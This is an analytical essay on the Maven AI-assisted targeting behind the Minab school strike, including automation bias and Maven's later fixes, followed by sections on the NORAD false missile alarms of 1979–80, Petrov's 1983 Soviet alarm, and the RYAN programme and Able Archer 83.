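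US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven. By day 11 the total had reached 5,500 (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). Cooper said at that point that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike. If that is accurate, a person approved the strike on the school. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that human approval is enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

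### What investigators have and have not established about AI's part

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that staff entered the site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven along with other potential targets, and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on the target lists took several minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. According to the officials, some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why the personnel expected this.

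If the officials are right, this was automation bias by omission. Because Maven gave no warning about the site, the staff assumed the intelligence was sound, although apparently nobody had assigned the system to check it. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but its first claim is consistent with the officials' account. Two people familiar with its contracts added that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

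No published evidence shows that a computer analyzed images of the school and misidentified it as a military building. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting also does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. It is also unknown whether Claude ranked the site or wrote anything about it, and whether the site would have been on the first day's list without Maven.

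Accounts differ on where the target came from. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* refers to an "AI-generated target list". Albergotti's sources thought the compound probably came from a list that people had compiled over decades, and said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Both accounts could be true, since Maven may have drawn up the first day's list from older human entries.

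Albergotti concluded in March that humans were to blame and AI was not. People did make the original error, but this conclusion is too simple given the accounts of over-reliance that emerged in September. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) more accurately describes AI as amplifying failures that already existed. A wrong database entry can go ten years without harming anyone until somebody acts on it, and Maven helped the military act on far more entries in a single day.

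### Too little time, or the wrong data

Defense One (2026) took the strike as a sign that Maven processes targets faster than people can validate them. The officials' account partly supports this, since they said the demand for an overwhelming first day had left less time to finalise targets. But lack of time can hardly explain why analysts left the building's entry unchanged in the years before the strike, when they looked at the building repeatedly and no war was forcing them to hurry.

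In Gaza, a reviewer with another hour to study the raw intelligence on a wrongly marked man might have found that his phone had changed hands. A reviewer at Central Command who spent another hour rereading the target file would have found the same wrong label, and perhaps felt surer of it. Albergotti similarly argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target without comparing new images with old ones.

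More time would have helped at Minab only if the reviewer had used it to look outside the file. That check could have been quick, because an internet search could have turned up the school. The time available for each target also depended on the number of reviewers as much as on the pace of the work. Twenty people working 12-hour days for the last two days before the war could have spent almost half an hour on each of 1,000 targets. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many reviewers there were.

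The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams bring in outside information by mapping where civilians live and work around a target. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because the military had decided to leave them out of the planning. Hegseth had also cut the teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. At half an hour per target, ten people could have reviewed 1,000 targets in little more than six working days, while one person would have needed about three months. It is uncertain whether the teams would have spotted the school, but they would have asked who used the building.

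### Changes to Maven since the strike

After the strike, Palantir added the kind of function that some staff had wrongly assumed Maven already had. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of another Bloomberg report, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes, some of which help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian or military use. The military has also added more publicly available information to the process and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

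These changes are well matched to the failure, because public information would have revealed the school. No figures are available on how many errors the new checks find or miss. The checks may also strengthen the habit that caused trouble in February, when staff were reassured by the absence of a warning from Maven even though it meant nothing. Staff will now have more reason to trust the absence of a warning, and will be less prepared for a stale record that the new checks also miss.

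Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a building as a school and an analyst removes the building from one day's list, somebody must also change the original record, or the building can reappear on another list. The 2019 remarks were lost at this step.

### Whether faster tools leave more time for checking

Supporters of Maven argue that it gives analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said that before such technology people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

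By Cukor's figures, which are a rough recollection, the same staff handling ten times as many targets must spend 30% of their time on analysis to give each target as much thought as before. That is possible with most of the gathering automated, and if they spent 60%, they could give each target twice as much thought. But an unnamed official says language models have made the work another five times faster. If the two gains multiply and the same staff handle fifty times as many targets, they would need 150% of their working time to give each one the original amount of thought. So the argument holds only while commanders limit the number of targets or add reviewers.

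Before the war with Iran, the time saved seems to have been used to produce more targets. None of the officials' accounts suggests that anyone used it to check the lists. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose in Somalia, where Maven was used early on, after the US military introduced the software. It found no evidence that Maven had reduced the harm. The rise does not prove that Maven caused the harm, since the number and type of strikes can change for many other reasons.

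The stronger argument for the tools is that they can do checks people skip. A program could compare every site on a target list with public maps and recent satellite images, and send the mismatches to a person. Such a check at Minab in January 2026 would have had a good chance of finding the school. The reviewer would then have spent the half hour on a building with a known discrepancy, rather than on one of a thousand entries that all looked equally sound.

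## False missile alarms at NORAD in 1979–80 and in the Soviet Union in 1983

In 1979 and 1980, screens at American command posts showed Soviet missile attacks that were not happening. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American attack. An intercontinental missile took about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so people had only minutes to check the warnings. They recognised each alarm as false, but during the American alarms bomber crews went to their aircraft before anyone had finished checking.

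### How many minutes there were

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their 1980 report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, put the flight time of a land-based missile at about 30 minutes. Submarines could fire from much closer, so their missiles would arrive sooner.

The warning time also depended on which sensor detected the missile. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, lists 25 to 30 minutes for satellites and about 15 minutes for the large radars used to detect land-based missiles. An older system, used to detect missiles launched from submarines off the American coast, provided three to seven minutes.

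Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. If satellites gave 25 minutes' warning and the president took seven, 18 minutes remained for checking the warning, reaching the president and sending out orders. If officers waited for the radars to confirm the attack 15 minutes before impact, eight minutes remained. For a missile from a nearby submarine, the president's decision alone could take all the available time.

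At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to say that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A radar had in fact picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

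Because time was short, the United States let some forces react before it had finished checking a warning. Bombers on the ground had only a few minutes to escape an attack, so the duty controller at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, could send crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines on an uncertain warning. Hart and Goldwater thought the short escape time made this prudent. They added that sending the bombers to attack would take many more steps, which senior civilian and military leaders controlled.

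### Two types of sensor

The American system relied on two different physical signs of a missile. Satellites detected the heat of the burning rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars tracked the missile itself some minutes later. Engineers call this dual phenomenology. It provides independent corroboration because whatever causes a false alarm in one type of sensor seldom causes one in the other. A radar doesn't respond to a large fire, for example. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. A heat-sensing satellite would not have responded to those echoes.

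The absence of a detection is also evidence. Suppose each type of sensor detects 99% of large attacks. If a screen shows hundreds of missiles but the satellites have detected nothing, the odds of a real attack fall by a factor of about 100. If the radars have detected nothing either, and the two types fail independently, the odds fall by a factor of about 10,000. But this applies only if the missiles would already be within the sensor's range, so a radar that detects nothing two minutes after a supposed launch on the other side of the world is very weak evidence against an attack.

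All the readings went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed them and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. Those three also received readings directly from the satellites and the newer coastal radars, called Pave Paws. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with some of the raw data it was supposed to be based on.

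### From display conference to attack conference

Command posts escalated warnings through telephone conferences. In a missile display conference, duty officers discussed a detection, and the NORAD commander judged whether it threatened North America. Meanwhile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD contacted the sensor sites. A possible threat led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and automatically started some precautions. If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference would bring in the president.

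Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences at each level:

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers held about seven display conferences a day, and over eighteen months only 147 concerned a possible threat. None of those was an attack. Given that base rate, anyone who joined a conference in 1980 had good reason to expect another false alarm. Repeated false alarms could also make officers careless. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in November 1979 that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

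NORAD's assessment largely determined how far a warning escalated. Under White House notification rules in the National Security Archive's collection, a threat assessment conference would immediately become a missile attack conference if NORAD had medium or high confidence in the threat, and a clear "no" from NORAD would end the process.

Comparing sensors could not settle every case. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, included four missile launches. The sensors detected the missiles correctly, but it was unclear where one of them was going. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the area in which it might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The officers needed a better estimate of the missile's path, and a second type of sensor would have confirmed only that the missile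 was real.

### Test data on the warning screens, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says the display looked like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD had been testing its new computer system with software that simulated such an attack, and the test data had entered the live warning display.

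Nobody could dismiss this attack as implausible. Seeing the same missiles on screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon did not help verify it either, because all the screens received the same data.

NORAD checked the warning independently by contacting the radar sites, which were not detecting an attack. Satellite data did not confirm one either. *November 9, 1979*, a short Air Force history item, says the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, says NORAD took six minutes.

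Meanwhile, ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which the president could command US forces in a nuclear war, took off without the president. Bomber crews boarded their planes. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews were on the highest alert, but Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites a New York Times report of a "low level alert" at missile bases.

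NORAD officers told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen a "very high probability" that the warning was false. That may be true, but they said it after the event and had an interest in appearing calm. Fighters took off despite any doubts the officers had at the time.

The alarm began when software under test somehow fed the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. No one had loaded the wrong tape, although press reports at the time blamed an employee for doing so. Wright repeats this version, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. More careful employees could prevent a tape mix-up, but not a failure caused by a design that allowed tests on the working system. NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the military built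 a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that their forces were under reliable control. Seven months later, another false alarm showed missiles on the screens.

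### A faulty chip, 3 June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test whether the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980 a chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so different command posts received different numbers.

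On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the screen at the alternate command centre showed 9,000. The numbers disappeared before anyone acted, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

The alarm on 3 June lasted 33 minutes, during which the satellites and radars detected no attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed it from the Senate report and declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The table mostly follows his times, which are in Eastern Daylight Time, though the sources disagree by a minute or so in places.

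| Time | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC ordered crews to their bombers and tankers to start engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC's screen cleared | NORAD gave the all-clear; SAC crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
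| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39–2:40 | Pentagon, soon afterwards: 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed | The Pentagon duty officer opened a missile display conference; NORAD judged the data false |
| 2:49 | | The duty officer raised it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reported that there was no attack |
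| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference ended, then the SAC alert |

Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different figures. The 220 missiles shown at the Pentagon had supposedly hit their targets, yet all four command posts were still in touch with one another.

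SAC's call to NORAD at 2:25 appears in the Senate report but in none of the other accounts Podvig used. If it took place, officers at the two posts were seeing different data without knowing it. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the data on NORAD's own screen did not pass through the faulty equipment. NORAD's screen was correct, but its staff could not see what their system was sending to everyone else.

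### Why it took half an hour to stop

According to Brown, the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. This makes it hard to explain why the incident lasted so long, and especially why the duty officer called a threat assessment conference at 2:49, nine minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the officer did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, and his objection is persuasive, because a threat assessment conference set off precautions of its own. This one put a command aircraft in the air over the Pacific.

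The president's emergency command aircraft had also taxied into position for take-off, a precaution that had begun automatically. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to the defense secretary, a senior watch officer told the crew to hold because the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens. The Pacific Command's aircraft did take off during the same alarm.

Podvig suspects that the officers' checklists gave them no way to declare that they did not trust the display. Senators Hart and Goldwater, by contrast, argued that officers would need a checklist under the pressure of a real attack, but that no checklist could cover every case. They also asked whether crews could recognise a real attack if false data came first. If officers are trained to suspect that an enemy may confuse the system on purpose, they will find it harder to dismiss nonsensical data.

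### Brzezinski's telephone call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a member of the National Security Council staff who later headed the CIA. As Gates tells it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Before calling the president, Brzezinski asked Odom to confirm the launch and the targets. Odom called back and said there were 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time and said other warning systems showed no launches.

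The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because the alarm that day began before 2:30 a.m. and SAC's figures of 200 and 2,020 add up to 2,220. Odom also wrote that he had listened to the June conference and found it "eerie". But Gates blames an exercise tape, which is the explanation for the November alarm, so he or Brzezinski may have merged the two events.

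If the June date is right, the danger may have been smaller than the story suggests. Under the White House rules, the communications duty officer joins a threat assessment conference, and NORAD had judged the data false by the time that conference began. If Odom learned of the alarm only then, NORAD already had information that could have stopped it. Brzezinski was still sensible to ask for confirmation. The second call seemed to provide it, but the larger number it reported had probably come from the same faulty equipment. Only the third call brought evidence from a separate source.

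### The alarm returns, 6 June 1980

After the incident NORAD installed a program to catch the error and ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault. The fault reappeared on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new program failed to stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds the Pentagon's screen showed six and the alternate command centre's showed 2,020.

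The Pentagon responded much more quickly this time. Its officers opened a missile display conference two minutes after the first false display and closed it two minutes later, once NORAD had said there was no attack. GAO appears to be mistaken in listing a threat assessment conference for that day. A White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says that officers kept the alarm below that level.

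SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and it ended the alert 17 minutes after the first false display. SAC had known for three days that NORAD's messages could report missiles that did not exist, but the duty officer was following a standing instruction to alert the crews at any indication of attack.

### What NORAD and SAC repaired

Investigators traced the alarms to a 46-cent chip. The evidence was good but incomplete, because NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Podvig points out that stray 2s do not explain the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May or the six reported on 6 June.

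Replacing the chip was therefore not enough, and the better repairs would work whichever part had failed. NORAD removed the spaces for missile numbers from the line-test message and added checks that each outgoing message matched the data behind it. A new display showed NORAD's staff what the other command posts were receiving, and NORAD's commander now had to release every warning. The command posts also kept special voice lines open so that officers could quickly identify a false display.

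SAC also changed its standing instruction to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with readings directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. Both sets of data had been available to SAC on 3 June, but the old instruction had not required anyone to compare them first.

Brown told Carter that other malfunctions would cause more false alarms despite these measures. But he also said, as quoted in Time, that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" because of ambiguous computer data. He worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning.

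Hart and Goldwater likewise concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war. GAO, however, told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible because nobody prepared to fire missiles on 3 June, but a faulty chip did cause aircraft to move, and the Soviet Union might have noticed. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers could react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a US defence official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

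Conditions were also favourable. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these accidents, argued that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis could have gone much worse. If the launches near the Kuril Islands had taken place on 3 June, for example, the sensors would have detected real missiles while the screens showed imaginary ones, and officers would have had to work out that the two were unrelated.

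### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the commander on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received reports from Soviet warning satellites. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) stresses how tense the period was. The United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. According to the Washington Post account used in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), Petrov's screens showed one missile launch from the United States, then more, for a total of five.

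The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Like the American satellites, they detected the heat of rocket motors. They travelled in elongated orbits and watched the American missile fields from a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space instead of the bright surface below.

This angle normally kept reflected sunlight out of the picture. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the sun, a satellite and a missile field lined up in an unusual way a few days after the autumn equinox. Sunlight then glanced off high clouds towards the satellite's sensor, and the computer classified the bright spots as rocket motors. The repeated launch reports did not make an attack more credible, since a single patch of sunlit cloud could have caused all of them.

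Petrov was deputy head of the department responsible for the Oko system's algorithms and spent most of his time adjusting its software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The Soviet military had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Because Petrov had worked on the system, he gave a high confidence level on the screen less weight than an officer who had only read the manual would have.

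In later interviews, he gave several reasons for his judgement. His training had taught him that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He distrusted the new system. He also had no confirmation from other equipment, including the ground radars, which Physics Today describes as more reliable.

That last reason was the weakest when Petrov made his decision. The radars could not detect missiles from America until the missiles rose above the horizon, minutes after the satellites reported the launch. Until then, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way. Petrov was not certain he was right, and he had to decide before the best available check could help him.

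### Whether Petrov withheld the warning

Petrov telephoned his superiors to report the alarm and told them it was false. He said so in interviews, and specialists on the Soviet system accept his account. Many retellings say instead that he chose not to pass the alarm on, or that he disobeyed an order to report it. He could hardly have hidden it, because the computer automatically sent an alarm up the chain of command once it classified a signal as a launch, so his contribution was to tell his superiors not to believe it.

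Petrov had no power to launch missiles. At least three levels of command stood above his bunker: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If all of them had believed the alarm, the General Staff and the political leadership could have issued a preliminary command, which would have prepared the missile forces to retaliate without launching anything.

Podvig argues that Petrov did not literally prevent a nuclear war. The Soviet Union had organised its forces to survive an attack and then strike back. In the early 1980s it was working on a way to launch while an attack was under way, but even then it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory. Podvig is also certain that somebody at a higher level would have recognised the alarm as false.

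Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, took the opposite view. He thought that leaders who had heard that an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to respond would have decided to retaliate. Podvig's argument is stronger on whether the Soviet Union would have launched, because it rests on how Soviet forces actually planned to operate. His certainty about the higher command posts is harder to accept, because officers there also feared a surprise attack and knew less than Petrov about the faults in Oko's software.

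Even a preliminary command would have mattered, since American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces preparing for war. Petrov gave his superiors a correct assessment early, when he could not be sure of it and a mistake in either direction would have been terrible. This describes his role more accurately than the popular title "the man who saved the world," which he doesn't seem to have claimed for himself.

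### A procedure and a judgement

The American officers could compare the processed display with raw sensor data, and a rule required NORAD to give an assessment. This check did not depend on who was on shift or what that person believed about the Soviet Union. It worked even in November 1979, when the false attack looked exactly like a real one. But it did not stop SAC from acting before comparing the data, or the Pentagon from continuing to hold conferences after NORAD had called the data false.

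Petrov relied much more on a reasonable preconception, that a real attack would begin with more than a handful of missiles. Podvig thinks that a human operator who could not reach the same conclusion would be of little use. An example with invented figures shows how much depended on this preconception. Suppose an alarm, together with the tension of 1983, has raised the chance of an attack to 91%, or odds of ten to one. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms show so few, then seeing five divides the odds by 50, and the chance of an attack drops to about 17%.

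If the officer thinks that one American attack in five would open with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders and command centres, the same five missiles lower the chance only to 80%. That belief was not absurd in 1983, when the American missiles due to be deployed in Europe had raised this fear. Two competent officers could have given opposite reports from the same screen, and nothing on it would have shown which was right.

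The American officers used some of the same reasoning in June 1980, when they noticed that the missile counts followed no sensible pattern, and it supported a conclusion they could also reach from the sensors. On 9 November 1979 that reasoning would have misled them, because an attack with 1,400 missiles was the kind both sides were trained to expect.

Soviet engineers later had Oko compare its readings with those of a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator. This satellite viewed the missile fields from a different direction, so sunlight reflected towards one satellite was unlikely to reach the other at the same moment. Because it also detected heat, it was a less independent check than a radar.

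## Operation RYAN and the Able Archer exercise, 1981–83

From 1981, Soviet intelligence watched for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise attack. The programme, called RYAN (from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack"), was meant to give warning days or weeks before a launch. The satellites that Stanislav Petrov monitored could detect a missile only after launch. In November 1983, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared a real attack.

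### Why Moscow wanted earlier warning

The historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the senior Soviet commanders of the early 1980s had seen Germany's surprise attack of 1941 as young men. They also knew that an exercise could be a useful disguise, since the Soviet Union had moved troops into Czechoslovakia under cover of one in 1968.

Short warning times added to Soviet worries. The most detailed American study of the period is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the independent President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that became public in 2015. The board estimated that Soviet radars in the late 1970s could give about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles, and that new radars and satellites had raised this to about 30 minutes by 1983. But NATO was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated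 that these would leave Moscow about eight minutes' warning.

That calculation assumed a range of 2,500 kilometres, but the missile's actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites. The fear was stronger because probably no more than three Soviet leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes RYAN as part of the Soviet answer to a possible "decapitation" strike, which would kill the leadership before it could order retaliation.

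### Parking lots and blood banks

RYAN included a search for clues abroad. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, did much of this work, and military intelligence had similar orders. In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent some of its foreign stations a preliminary list of things to look for. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has a translation of a later KGB catalogue, from November 1984.

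Some of the indicators were military, such as the distribution of protective suits to troops or extra maintenance on nuclear missiles. Others, Miles found, came from everyday life:

- unusually full parking lots at government buildings
- officials abruptly leaving dinners and receptions
- large blood drives
- museums closing to move their collections
- large transfers of assets to banks in neutral countries
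- the mass slaughter of livestock

The list reached its final length of 292 items only in 1986. A list this long produces alarms in peacetime too. If each item turned up for innocent reasons on one day in a hundred, officers would find about three items on an average day. If the items were also unrelated, officers would find at least one on about 19 days in 20.

Many of the items are related, since a single budget crisis could fill a ministry's parking lot, keep secretaries at work late and call officials away from dinner.

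The programme still grew. The KGB received funding for 300 new positions, according to East German notes described by Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog.

### A score for relative strength

The other part of RYAN was a computer model. According to the board, it was meant to measure the balance of strength between the two sides and warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that a preemptive Soviet attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped* quotes the 1990 report's description of a database with "over 40,000 weighted elements". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) notes that these covered military, political and economic matters and included indicators from agents abroad. By 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45% of American power.

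A simple version of such a score would be:

score = 100 × (sum of each weight × the Soviet value) ÷ (sum of each weight × the American value)

Suppose the score combines just two factors, missiles and the economy. The two sides are equal in missiles, at 100 each, but the Soviet economy rates 30 against an American 100. If both factors have the same weight, the Soviet score is 65. If the economy counts three times as much as missiles, the score drops to about 48, although neither country has changed. Someone has to choose the weights, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell how much that choice affected it.

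The assumption used to interpret the score was a more serious problem than the arithmetic. American intelligence concluded in a 1988 estimate, which the board quotes, that KGB analysts assumed the United States might be inclined to attack if it gained decisive superiority. The score measured strength, and analysts could treat it as a warning about intentions only by relying on this assumption. Better data on tanks or steel production could make the score more accurate but would not test the assumption.

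Someone who rejected the premise that the United States would attack once its lead was large enough could accept the 45% figure and conclude that the Soviet Union had an economic problem, while a believer would see war coming closer. The United States had not attacked in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, which was some evidence against the premise. A believer could reply that it had far fewer weapons then. People are less likely to have this argument when they are shown a percentage than when they are shown a sentence that states the premise openly.

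Some officials in the Soviet bloc had doubts. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought RYAN was a "burdensome waste of time" based on a far-fetched idea. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official in Moscow, pointed out that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought people should be just as sceptical of Soviet systems.

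It is also doubtful that the model worked in 1983. The board believed that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on it during the scare, but Miles shows that the KGB was still running RYAN from a research institute. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German officials in October 1983 that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had yet to be taken. KGB experts were still explaining the system to their East German colleagues the following August, according to a note by the Stasi (1984), East Germany's security ministry. Miles has the better evidence on this point, because Kryuchkov was speaking privately to allies a month before Able Archer. The 45% score also dates from 1984, so it is weak evidence of what anyone in Moscow believed in November 1983.

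### How the reports fed the fear

Officers could collect clues before the computer was ready. The best-known witness to how this collection worked is Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence.

Headquarters told its stations to look for preparations for an attack, and they had to report alarming information even if their own officers did not believe it. An officer in London might therefore report a blood drive that he considered routine. His report would reach Moscow alongside similar ones from other capitals, and Gordievsky told his British debriefers that the London reports had reinforced the fears at headquarters. Headquarters then pressed for more. After Yuri Andropov, a former KGB chief, became Soviet leader in November 1982, stations learned that RYAN had "acquired an especial degree of urgency", as CrimeReads recounts in *Oleg Gordievsky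 the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of*.

Because officers sent reports whether or not they believed them, the reports were very weak evidence of an attack, and an increase in their number mainly showed that headquarters had asked more insistently.

American agencies may have added to the alarming reports the Soviets were collecting. The FBI told the board that some material passed to the Soviets through double agents could have suggested that the United States was able and willing to strike first.

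Headquarters could have weakened the loop by asking each officer to estimate how likely the innocent explanation was and to report signs that no attack was coming. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had one source who could report such signs. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, reported during Able Archer that he saw no indication of preparations for war.

The account of the loop depends heavily on Gordievsky, who had an interest in making his story seem important. East German notes give it some support, as they contain hints of worry about a lack of "clear-headedness" over RYAN. Miles rejects most of Gordievsky's conclusions but agrees that Warsaw Pact intelligence officers passed on all kinds of unsubstantiated rumours. However, Gordievsky also said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously. If officers at headquarters felt the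 same way, the loop would have produced many reports but less fear.

### What was new in Able Archer 83

NATO held Able Archer every year to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Staff at command posts exchanged messages about an imaginary war, without moving large numbers of troops. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes.

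According to Miles, the exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. A British intelligence summary gives 2 to 11 November, but a letter in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) points out that a US Air Force report written after the exercise contradicts those dates.

Soviet listeners who knew the earlier exercises would have noticed several changes. According to the British summary, which the National Security Archive published in a 2025 collection, NATO had substantially altered its message formats and its procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In previous years the imaginary forces had started at General Alert, the highest state of readiness. In 1983, messages sent before the exercise moved them from normal readiness up through each stage of alert, as would happen in a real crisis.

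American forces also practised handling nuclear warheads, and aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Able Archer was the last part of a larger series of exercises, Autumn Forge, in which 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Jones and colleagues add that some participants mistakenly referred to B-52 bomber flights as nuclear "strikes".

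Other features made the exercise look less threatening. The White House kept Ronald Reagan, the vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it to signal that it was only a rehearsal. East German military intelligence knew much of the script in advance and told its readers that the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation.

### How Soviet forces reacted

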